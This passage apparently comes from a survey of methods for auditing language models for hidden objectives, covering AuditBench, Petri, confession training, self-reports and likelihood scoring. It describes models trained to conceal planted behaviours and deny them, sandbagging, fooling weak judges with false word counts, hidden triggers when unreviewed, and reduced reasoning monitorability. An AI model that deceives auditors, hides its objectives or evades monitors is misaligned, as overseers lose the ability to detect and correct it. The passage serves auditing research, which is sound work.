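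The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which testers had observed the behaviour.

Many of these models readily confessed when asked, which made them too easy to audit. An automated interrogator therefore collected confessions, and another model rewrote the replies to remove them. Half of the models were then trained on the rewritten replies. The other half were trained with a method called KTO, using the rewritten replies as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones, and these models confessed less. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models.

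The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write the target's system prompt, send messages and continue a conversation with no limit on the number of turns. The agent read replies, formed guesses and tried something else until it had written 25,000 tokens. It then had to submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another model checked whether any of them was right. With each set of tools, the agent investigated every model 16 times, for a total of 896 runs.

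| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user-turn sampling or text completion, used by the agent unaided | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user-turn sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

In user-turn sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, it continues plain text with no chat format. Training against confession mostly concerns what the target writes as the assistant, so it may reveal something about a hidden objective in these other modes. "Scaffolded" means a helper model writes a varied batch of inputs, runs them all on the target and gives the agent the results.

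Scaffolded user-turn sampling, which has the target write users' messages, worked very well on the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. The target kept producing users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies, and found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The agent rarely found the bias with chat alone.

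Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates this kind of probing. An auditor model expands short scenario descriptions into whole conversations with the target, and a judge model scores the transcripts. For the tool's first release, described in *Petri*, Anthropic tested 14 leading models on 111 scenarios. AuditBench's agent received summaries of the 50 most worrying Petri transcripts for each target. The summaries lowered the agent's overall success rate but helped it recognize some behaviours. It recognized undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, up from 17 with chat alone, but its successes with a bias towards animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. The deference figures are more relevant than the overall rate to someone who suspects sycophancy.

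White-box tools had mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On the models with KTO training, the tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

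How a model had learned its behaviour affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and then had KTO training. On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents. The four groups are the same size, so its average on the other two works out at only about 31%.

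The scoring behind these rates is also lenient, because wrong guesses carry no penalty. In a real audit, nine false accusations alongside one correct one would be a serious problem. A run also counts as a success if the agent names the behaviour, even if it is wrong about the cause. The game with human teams was stricter, since the teams had to explain why the model behaved as it did.

Chat alone reliably revealed flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding, because the models showed them in ordinary replies. An assistant that tries to keep the meal-delivery founder emotionally attached might therefore be fairly easy to detect. The investigator would still need to find out whether the behaviour came from its training or its instructions.

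### Why good tools did not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without making the agent more successful. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When it had prefilling, it often made the target begin with words that the target would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose. The scaffolded tools did better largely because they left the agent fewer decisions about whether and how to use them.

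Other tools distracted the agent. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as usual, and in half of these runs its questions were about Petri's themes, such as self-preservation. Many of Petri's standard scenarios involve high-stakes sabotage, which had little to do with the planted behaviours. Honesty steering, which pushes the target's activations in a direction associated with honest answers, often made models admit to misconduct they hadn't engaged in, and the agent then wasted time following up on these false admissions.

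The agent also misread evidence it had seen. One model had learned to hardcode the answers to programming tests. A sparse autoencoder showed concepts related to the format of such tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model had learned to become much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent reported sycophancy instead.

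That model could mislead a test for drift. Its enthusiasm grows over a long conversation and falls again in a fresh one, as it would with drift, but the cause is in its weights. An investigator could compare several long conversations in which the user is cheerful, bored or critical. If the enthusiasm rises on the same schedule in all of them, the content of the conversation probably isn't responsible.

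Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger agent may use the same tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding to matter less as agents improve.

### When training ties a behaviour to a prompt

All 56 AuditBench models run with a system prompt saying that they are PRISM-4, a fictional model from Nexus Research. The prompt doesn't mention the planted behaviour. But the training documents describe evaluations of PRISM-4, and the example conversations come from a model that was playing PRISM-4, so the persona is part of the training. If an investigator deleted the prompt and the behaviour weakened, a simple comparison would suggest that the behaviour came from the prompt, even though training planted it.

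Ordinary training can create such links by accident. Mixing harmless data into the insecure-code training that Betley et al. studied seemed to stop the model from expressing harmful aims elsewhere. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on such mixtures and asked it general questions unrelated to code. Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. The researchers then used a system prompt to tell the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. A model trained on data with only 20% insecure code then gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

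The formatting instruction is harmless, and many operators write something similar so that their software can read the replies. An operator who tested such a model with and without it would find a huge difference and could easily blame the instruction, while a developer who tested only without it would conclude that the model was fine. Dubiński and colleagues also found that openly asking for insecure code during training doesn't fully prevent the harmful effect. In GPT-4.1, the effect returned when the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

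Some trained behaviours appear only under the prompt used in training, while others spread to other prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recall that OpenAI once rewarded a chatbot for metaphors about creatures while it played a nerdy persona, and that the chatbot then started mentioning goblins under other personas. They propose that a model has a default persona that influences all the others. On this account, training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared persona, so the behaviour spreads, while training under a more unusual prompt mainly changes the persona specific to that prompt.

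They tested this on 120 fine-tuned models, made from two small base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. If $B(s)$ is how strongly a model shows the behaviour under prompt $s$, and $s_0$ is the prompt used in training, then

$$\text{narrowness} = B(s_0) - \text{average of } B(s) \text{ over the other prompts}.$$

A model that flatters in 60% of replies under its training prompt and 10% under the others would have a narrowness of 50 points. Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each training prompt moved the model's activations from their default before training. Greater distance was associated with narrower behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B. The paper's abstract says "similarity", but the results show distance. The correlation varied between behaviours, and Zhao and colleagues suggest using the distance to rank prompts, not to predict how far a behaviour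 will spread.

If the same holds for larger models, removing a persona will mislead most when the model was trained with a distinctive one. Suppose a developer trained a model to flatter while it played an exuberant coach for founders. Without the coach prompt, the flattery would largely disappear, and the operator would blame the prompt's wording. Trying the same prompt on another developer's model would help catch the mistake.

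An auditor may not know which prompt to try. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five models that misbehave only when the system prompt indicates that nobody will review the replies. When it does, one of the models ignores logical flaws in the user's reasoning. For each model, they made a control without the hidden behaviour. Ten kinds of prompting attack, including prefilling, did not distinguish the models from their controls.

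The researchers then trained each model on blatant examples of the behaviour, without the special system prompt, while allowing only a small share of the weights to change. When 5% of the weights could change, every model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control did. If too many could change, both models learned the behaviour, and if too few could, neither did. An auditor can use this method without knowing the trigger, but has to suspect the behaviour and have permission to train the model. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

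### Are planted flaws easier to find?

Most of this evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. Such flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 model organisms and shows that training on a narrow topic leaves traces that researchers can find by comparing the trained model with the original. A flaw that grew out of millions of varied examples may leave no such traces. Marks and colleagues also spelled out their model's secret in its training documents. When they gave it no prompt, 2.4% of the texts it produced revealed information about the errors in reward models.

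Planted flaws can also be harder to find than accidental ones, because researchers often train the model to conceal them. A developer who accidentally rewards approval has no reason to train the model not to confess. In the game's original model, user-turn sampling revealed the secret in 1.2% of samples and text completion in 11.4%. In the Llama version, both rates fell to nearly zero after its own training against confession.

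Making a model organism more realistic can make it harder or easier to audit, depending on the details of the planted flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted gender or race bias. For gender bias, one interpretability tool revealed less in models that had kept more of their original chat quality (correlation −0.40). For race bias, it revealed more in models that were more accurate in their own field (+0.49).

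Tests on flaws that nobody planted would be better evidence, and Kane and colleagues report two. An earlier large search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it hadn't run, but none that made it rage at users or recommend hard drugs. When they trained only 5% of the usual adapter weights, the false claims about code reached 64% of their level under full training, while the other two behaviours stayed at 0%. The method also distinguished Gemma 3, which tends to express distress in long conversations, from two models that don't. These results show that at least one auditing method works on such flaws. But other researchers had already discovered both flaws, and neither is known to be an objective.

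The objection is strong enough to rule out reading AuditBench's success rates as the chance of catching a hidden objective that arose naturally. The rates are more useful for comparing tools, if the comparison covers several kinds of training. The low rates on the hardest models are still worrying, because each of those models had a definite flaw and the agent had ten guesses.

### Automated audits in system cards

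Developers now run similar audits on models before release and describe the results in system cards, the reports published with new models. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the company's method, each model goes through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and is scored on roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. The investigator model can write the system prompt, invent tool results, prefill replies and rewind a conversation to try something else.

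In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls the model its most aligned to date on this audit, with better scores than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety of measures. These scores compare behaviour across the chosen scenarios, so a model with a hidden objective that none of them triggered could also score well.

Such audits can find ordinary faults in released models. When Anthropic ran its auditing agent on its own and OpenAI's models in 2025, it found none egregiously misaligned but was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy with every model except OpenAI's o3. Anthropic also reported in January 2026 that its audits before release can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, which is easier to catch than a model that hides what it is doing.

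A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested led to modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful system prompts. Anthropic has tried to make the tests more realistic. Its *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures against this problem. The third version of Petri has an add-on called Dish, which can run the tests with the system prompt and surrounding software used in real deployments. That should also help to reveal behaviour that depends on the prompt, at least for the prompts that the auditor has.

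The judge models may have blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that they come largely from the same family as the model under test, so they may agree because they share assumptions. Anthropic has handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used the tool to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Independent developers make the tool more credible, but the choice of judge model still matters.

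Anthropic's audit of behaviour is only part of its assessment. The contents pages of two of its system cards also list a review of training data and monitoring of the model's use inside the company. The blind game suggests that training data may be especially useful for finding a hidden objective. Outside auditors can run Petri on a commercial model but usually can't read its training data, which puts them in much the same position as Team 4.

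## Asking the assistant about its own motives

Any user can ask the assistant to explain itself. The founder with the meal-delivery plan could ask, "Why did you never mention the loss on each order?" The assistant might reply that it wanted to build confidence before going into the figures. That may be true, but a language model writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by continuing the text in front of it, so a plausible reason may have had nothing to do with the original reply.

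### Why the answer can be wrong

The assistant may have no access to the cause of its behaviour. Its input contains the conversation and its instructions, but no record of which answers raters preferred during post-training. How a model learned a behaviour also seems to affect whether it can describe that behaviour. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) note in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that, before the AuditBench models were trained not to confess, those that had learned a behaviour from documents about it readily described it when asked, while those that had learned it from example conversations rarely did. A habit of flattery learned from raters' preferences would probably be more like the behaviours learned from example conversations.

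The operator may also have told the assistant to keep its instructions confidential. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 secret objectives and told it not to reveal them. When they asked whether it had a secret objective, it never admitted to one.

Training that penalizes admission can have the same effect. Prasanna and colleagues questioned the AuditBench models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On average, these models admitted their behaviour in 4%, 7% or 22% of answers, depending on the system prompt. None of those with the stronger training exceeded 1%.

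Finally, the model may make up a story afterwards, and the story may contradict itself. In a single comment, the agent MJ Rathbun attributed an order to its operator and claimed to have deployed itself. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found similar contradictions when they put yes-or-no questions to two versions of Llama 3.3 70B, the ordinary model and the replica of Anthropic's model that secretly tries to please reward models. Each said that it had a hidden objective and also that it had no secret objective. The replica also falsely claimed to be planning to take over the world, and denied that anyone had trained it to exploit errors in reward models. An auditor who asked only about a "hidden objective" would have got a true confession from the replica and a false one from the ordinary model, with no way to tell them apart.

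### Training a model to admit its mistakes

Li and colleagues tried to make such answers more reliable by training models to report on themselves, a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer from the assistant and once with a wrong one. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. Training GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations taught it to get some facts wrong and then admit it. None of the conversations mentioned a hidden objective.

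The researchers then gave the model four long tasks with a secret aim in the system prompt. In one, it booked travel for a conference while favouring American Airlines, although those flights cost far more. In another, it tutored a user while trying to obtain their email address. The researchers ran each task 20 times with the secret aim and 20 times without it, and questioned the model ten times about each run.

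They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of secret aims that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. A perfect score is 1. The trained model averaged 0.98 on a direct question about secret objectives, while ordinary GPT-4.1 scored 0. False confessions occurred in 0 to 1% of interrogations about runs with no secret aim. When the researchers asked what the aim was, the trained model revealed 28 to 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the ordinary model revealed none. The trained model's F1 score also depended on the wording of the question, and was only 0.32 and 0.55 on two questions about whether its behaviour was harmful.

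The secret aims were in the system prompt, so the model could read them when it answered. The trained model still scored 0.90 on the direct question when Li and colleagues asked it about runs that ordinary GPT-4.1 had carried out. The result therefore shows that training can make a model more willing to disclose its instructions, but not that the model can identify a habit that post-training left in its weights. Li and colleagues caution that objectives learned in training might behave differently.

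Some of the admissions may also come from the fine-tuned model being less likely to obey its system prompt, which includes the order to keep an objective secret. When the system prompt conflicted with a user request, the model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the admissions but probably doesn't explain all of them.

The effect also depends on how the developer frames the training. In one variant, every training conversation began with a system prompt telling the model to admit factual mistakes when asked. The fine-tuned model then revealed none of the details on two of the four tasks. A broader prompt about an assistant that values honesty above all else increased what the model revealed on two tasks. Perhaps the narrow prompt already explained the admissions, so the model learned to follow that instruction rather than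 to be more candid in general. Similarly, in the insecure-code experiments, training on the bad code had less effect on other conversations when the prompts openly asked for it.

### A second character that reviews the first

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, train a second character to review the assistant's answers. The second character is in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software can switch on and off. The assistant answers with the adapter off, so training the second character can't change those answers. The software then switches the adapter on and inserts a sentence such as "I should honestly review if I did anything wrong", and the second character writes a review that ends in a pass or a fail.

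To create training examples, the researchers gave a model the same task under two system prompts, one neutral and one likely to cause misbehaviour. For sycophancy, the latter might tell the model to avoid upsetting an essay's author. Another model saw the answers under both prompts and wrote the reviews that the second character learned to imitate.

Dietz and colleagues tested the method on the Llama replica of Anthropic's model. Half of the answers under review exploited one of the invented errors in reward models.

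| Reviewer | Flawed answers detected | False alarms on clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| Second character, best version | 96.6% | 4.7% |

Leaving out training topics related to reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) hardly changed the result. The second character's reviews often named the bias involved, and many mentioned the fictional Oxford study from the training documents.

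When flaws are rare, even a 4.7% false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. If 10 answers in 1,000 were flawed, the second character would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 47 of the 990 clean ones.

The comparison with ordinary Llama shows that the second character can use something the model learned, but it could be using knowledge of the biases rather than remembering a motive. A reviewer that knows reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes with chocolate can flag a chocolate recipe without knowing why the assistant wrote it. A better control would be a model that had read the documents about the biases but never learned to exploit them. If it detected nearly as many flawed answers as the second character, that character's success would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

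Dietz and colleagues tried to measure self-knowledge in a separate experiment with Gemma 3 12B. They paired answers with the wrong system prompts, so that a reviewer relying on the prompt would make mistakes. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for a reviewer trained on Gemma's own answers and by 4.5 points for one trained on another model's answers. The researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of the model's own reasoning. They call the estimate approximate, and it suggests that clues in the text account for much of the performance.

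### Confessions

OpenAI instead built self-reporting into reinforcement learning. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores only the confession, and its score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

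In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model failed to follow its instructions and then didn't confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI's wording suggests this is a share of all cases, not only those with misbehaviour. If so, and if the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, it failed to confess to about 11% of its misbehaviour.

One experiment used a weak judge to grade both a model's answers and its confessions. The task was to write sentences of exact lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by putting a false word count after each sentence. But its confessions became more accurate during training, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) argues that confessing is easier than lying here because the model can point to the fault and the judge can quickly confirm it.

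That argument doesn't cover a false report that nothing is wrong. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a critical reply, points out that "this is fine" is as hard to verify as the main answer. The meal-delivery assistant might report that it gave balanced feedback, and the judge would have to check the plan's figures to find out that it hadn't.

An assistant may also misreport its motives because it is honestly confused. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. If post-training taught an assistant that enthusiastic feedback is good feedback, it may not recognise its enthusiasm as a fault to confess.

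A model can also confess to an act without giving its motive, which is the most important part of the answer for someone trying to find the cause of a behaviour. Barak and colleagues tested a newer version on sandbagging, deliberately doing badly on a test. The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most cases that the judge counted as missed confessions, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

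### Reports on what a model has learned

Two other methods from 2026 are meant to make a model describe its trained habits, not just its latest answer. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) starts with many copies of a model, each trained to show a different known behaviour. The researchers then train a single adapter that can be added to any of these copies to make it describe its own behaviour. A further training stage is meant to reduce invented reports, using copies left out of the first stage and a judge that scores each report for accuracy.

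Prasanna and colleagues question an imitation of the suspect model. They trained ordinary Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the AuditBench models' answers to general chat requests, hoping it would learn the hidden behaviour faster than the habit of hiding it. Under three system prompts, the original models confessed in 4%, 7% and 22% of answers, and the imitations confessed in 16%, 40% and 65%. The imitations' figures are peak rates, because the researchers questioned each imitation at several stages of training and kept the highest result.

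The imitations did more than repeat what they had seen. One original becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, which single replies can't show. Its imitation learned only from single replies, yet it described this pattern in over 80% of answers under the prompt that worked best. But the method gained much less when the imitating model was smaller or the original had the stronger training against confession.

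### Written reasoning as a second kind of testimony

An investigator who can read a model's chain of thought can compare it with the reply, which is especially useful for telling ignorance from concealment. If the meal-delivery assistant works out the loss on each order in its reasoning and then leaves it out of the reply, it didn't overlook the loss. The reasoning may even include a motive for the omission, such as an instruction to encourage founders.

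Cooney and colleagues trained models to show this kind of gap. One model wrote in its reasoning that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this, then denied it in its reply. GPT-5.5 Pro read the reasoning and replies and judged whether the trained models were lying, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5). The researchers' method partly guaranteed this result, because they had verified the hidden beliefs by reading the models' reasoning and had discarded runs in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of them.

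The assistant's reasoning is less reliable evidence of its motives when it doesn't mention one. Dietz and colleagues cite two studies of this problem. In Chen et al., Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time. Earlier work by Turpin et al. found that models wrote plausible reasoning that left out the biases behind their answers. So if the assistant's reasoning discusses only the strengths of the plan, a habit of flattery or a hidden objective could still be the cause of its answer.

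Barak and colleagues compared a model's written reasoning with its confessions as evidence for a monitor, a second model that checks the first. Some of their tests asked whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which is close to asking about motive. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with reasoning. Reasoning can also reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. But confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning, which could matter if reasoning becomes harder to read.

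In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model could evade monitoring under adversarial conditions, though this finding comes largely from tests where OpenAI told the model to do so.

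### When a self-report counts as evidence

A confession means little unless the investigator knows how often a model without the objective would make the same one. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models about four AuditBench behaviours that the models had not been trained to show. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed in 17.5 to 20% of answers, depending on the behaviour, and two Qwen models did so in 0 to 2.5%. A false-confession rate measured on one model therefore can't be assumed to apply to another.

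The rate of false confessions also depends on the objective. In a control, Prasanna and colleagues trained Llama to imitate a model with no hidden behaviour. Under the most productive prompt, false confessions peaked at 1.5% or less for 12 of the 14 behaviours, but at 16.5% for both emotional bonding and self-promotion. When pressed to name a goal, the model often invented one about keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer. The founder should therefore be especially wary of believing the assistant if it says it was trying to keep them coming back.

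Suppose an auditor asks each of 100 assistants one question about its motives, and 10 of them aim to make users emotionally attached. Imitations of a model with this behaviour, called emotional bonding, reached a confession rate of 100%, so all 10 would confess. But with a false-confession rate of about 17%, so would about 15 of the other 90, and only 10 of the 25 confessions would be true. A rate of 1.5% would produce only one or two false confessions.

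A developer could find the right rate by putting the same questions to a version of the model from before the suspected training. The count should separate refusals from denials, because an assistant that says it can't discuss its instructions hasn't denied that they caused the behaviour. The grading instructions in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) make this separation with three categories: confession, no confession, and other, which includes refusing to assess the earlier answer.

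The investigator also needs evidence of the cause that doesn't come from the assistant's own account. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that a machine's report about an inner state should be accepted only if researchers can identify that state independently of the report it is meant to explain. Cooney and colleagues ran a similar test on the model that claimed in its reasoning to know the user was female. They asked it for translations into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender, and checked whether it chose the feminine forms.

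The meal-delivery assistant's operator could check its explanation independently with a controlled comparison. Suppose the assistant says it didn't mention the loss because of an instruction to encourage founders, and the operator deletes that instruction. If most replies then mention the loss, the explanation was largely right, and asking saved the operator from testing every line of the prompt. If hardly any more replies mention it than before, the explanation was mostly wrong, even if the assistant quoted the instruction word for word.

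## Scoring an assistant's answers against rival explanations

An investigator who doesn't trust the assistant's account of itself can still use its replies as evidence. A single reply may fit every explanation. But across many replies, one explanation may make the exact wording slightly more probable than another does, and a program can add up these small differences.

### How wording can favour an explanation

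The likelihood of an explanation is the probability that it gives to what the investigator observed. Suppose an encouraging coach would open a reply with "What a great idea" 20% of the time, and an assistant trying to keep its user engaged would do so 10% of the time. That opening is twice as probable under the first explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Bayes' rule shows how far this should move the investigator's opinion:

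$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

If the investigator already thought the coach three times as probable as the engagement objective, the odds rise from 3 to 6.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. This product is tiny even for a fifty-word reply, so researchers add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. A likelihood ratio of 2 becomes a log-likelihood ratio of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. A negative value favours the second explanation.

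Researchers test such a score on replies whose cause they know and often report the AUC, which is the probability that the score correctly ranks two randomly chosen replies, one of each kind. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC well below 0.5 means the score usually ranks the pair the wrong way round.

### Persona-header likelihood evaluation

Amram applies this idea to hidden instructions with a method called persona-header likelihood evaluation. A base model does the scoring, because on the persona selection account it has already learned many characters and may recognise how each of them would write. The method has five steps:

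1. Write a one-paragraph description of the assistant under each explanation. One of Amram's begins "The assistant secretly wants to inflict harm upon the user".
2. Put the first description at the top of a plain-text transcript, as a header, and add the question that the user asked.
3. Have the base model calculate the log-probability of the assistant's actual reply as the next part of that transcript.
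4. Do the same with the second description and subtract.
5. Repeat with replies to other questions and add up the differences.

For a reply $x$ to a question $q$, with headers $h_A$ and $h_B$, the difference is

$$\Lambda(x) = \log P(x \mid h_A, q) - \log P(x \mid h_B, q),$$

and the score for $k$ replies is $\Lambda(x_1) + \dots + \Lambda(x_k)$. The base model doesn't write anything or give an opinion, and the method needs no training on labelled examples.

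For the meal-delivery assistant, header A might describe an assistant that wants to encourage new founders, and header B one that wants its user to keep coming back. These log-probabilities are invented:

| Reply about | Under header A | Under header B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pitch | −61.2 | −62.0 | +0.8 |
| A supplier | −48.5 | −48.1 | −0.4 |
| Hiring a cook | −70.3 | −71.4 | +1.1 |
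| Sum | −180.0 | −181.5 | +1.5 |

Taken at face value, the three replies are $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times as probable under header A. An investigator who started with even odds would then give the coach a probability of 82%.

### Results with thirty answers

Amram tested the method on Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The post-trained version answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about getting too much change from a cashier. In one condition, its system prompt gave it a secret desire to harm the user but added that it had no opportunity to do so here and should therefore be helpful, harmless and honest. In another, the secret desire was to become the user's closest friend. Amram then removed replies that contained suspicious words or that a judge model flagged as odd.

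The remaining replies look innocent. When asked about a group member who had done very little work, the secretly harmful version recommended talking to them privately and, if necessary, involving the instructor. The secretly friendly version suggested raising the problem politely and redistributing the tasks. The base model scored the first reply +0.7 and the second −1.4, where positive scores favour the explanation that the assistant is secretly harmful.

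A single reply gives only a weak signal. The AUC for distinguishing secret harm from no system prompt is 0.62 with one reply and 0.94 with 30. Amram also gave prompted classifiers the two candidate system prompts and had them pick which one had produced each reply. On the same comparison, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and Olmo's post-trained version scored 0.36.

Olmo's low score is surprising because its own probabilities can be used to identify the hidden instruction. When Amram used the post-trained model to calculate how probable each reply was under the real system prompts, one reply was enough to reach an AUC of 0.97. So a model can fail to identify its hidden instruction when asked, even though the instruction has clearly changed the probabilities of its words.

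Amram ran similar tests with system prompts about loving owls, eagles or trains, and with a task that only asks the model to continue a series of numbers. These are the AUCs with 30 replies:

| System prompts compared | Type of reply | Base model | Better prompted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly harmful, none | Advice | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Secretly harmful, secretly friendly | Advice | 0.88 | 0.64 |
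| Loves owls, loves trains | Advice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Loves owls, loves eagles | Advice | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Loves owls, loves trains | Numbers | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Loves owls, none | Numbers | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Secretly harmful, secretly friendly | Numbers | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The last row is a failure, since 0.52 is no better than chance. The comparison of owls with eagles is also fragile, because the base model's AUC on advice fell to 0.56 when Amram told the models not to mention their favourite animal. The base model may therefore have been picking up words or a style associated with each bird.

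The base model's advantage over prompted classifiers also depends on how the classifiers are prompted. An earlier version of the study used owls against eagles in number sequences as its main example. Once Amram corrected the classifiers by showing them the two options in both orders, they scored 0.77 on that example, close to the base model's 0.84. The comparisons involving secret harm in advice still show a large gap after that correction.

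### Choosing only among the listed explanations

The method can only rank the explanations people have listed. If the real cause isn't among them, a wrong explanation still comes first.

A longer list makes the task harder too. When Amram offered six possible system prompts, the base model chose the right one 50% of the time from ten replies and 56% from thirty, compared with 17% for guessing. Amram had to leave out any description of a simply helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model scores that description as the best match for almost any post-trained model's reply. This is a problem for auditors, who will often want to know whether the assistant is merely being helpful.

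A vague description doesn't solve the problem. Amram tried a header saying that the assistant had a hidden intention, without naming one. It separated the secretly harmful replies from unprompted ones with an AUC of 0.95. But it also separated the owl-loving replies from unprompted ones perfectly, even though the owl prompt contained no secret. The header mostly detected that the model had received some system prompt. Nearly every commercial assistant has one, so an auditor who used this header could mistake an ordinary persona for a hidden objective.

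The wording of specific headers seems to matter less than the strength of the original instruction. In Amram's main tests of owls against trains, rewritten headers still gave AUCs of 0.87 to 1.00. The AUC for the same comparison fell to between 0.59 and 0.77 when the system prompt said only that the model was fascinated by owls, or that the owl was its favourite animal. A mild instruction to be encouraging might be similarly hard to detect.

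### Why the raw score overstates the evidence

The 82% in the meal-delivery example would be right only if the base model's probabilities were accurate. Amram checked this by fitting

$$P(A \mid \Lambda) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\Lambda + b)}},$$

where an accurate score would have $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. For single replies, $a$ ranged from 0.11 to 0.75 and was typically about 0.3. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0$, the sum of 1.5 supports a probability of only 61%.

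Ignoring the offset $b$ can mislead even more. For secret harm against no prompt with 30 replies, Amram's fit gives $a = 0.19$ and $b = -2.13$. Taken at face value, a summed score of +10 would mean odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of secret harm. With the correction, the probability of secret harm is about 44%, so the evidence slightly favours the innocent explanation. The score has to pass 11 before it favours secret harm. This error doesn't lower the AUC of 0.94, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. But an auditor with one suspicious assistant has no other scores to rank it against, and needs to know what probability its score implies.

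One remedy is to run the audited model with each candidate description as its system prompt, score the replies, and fit $a$ and $b$ to the scores. Amram fitted this correction on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, where it removed most of the error. Corrections taken from another model family or another pair of explanations generally didn't work. Even the successful test was a best case, because the correction was fitted on the same model that was under investigation. A model that acquired an objective in training may behave differently from the same model prompted to have that objective.

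### The character and where it came from

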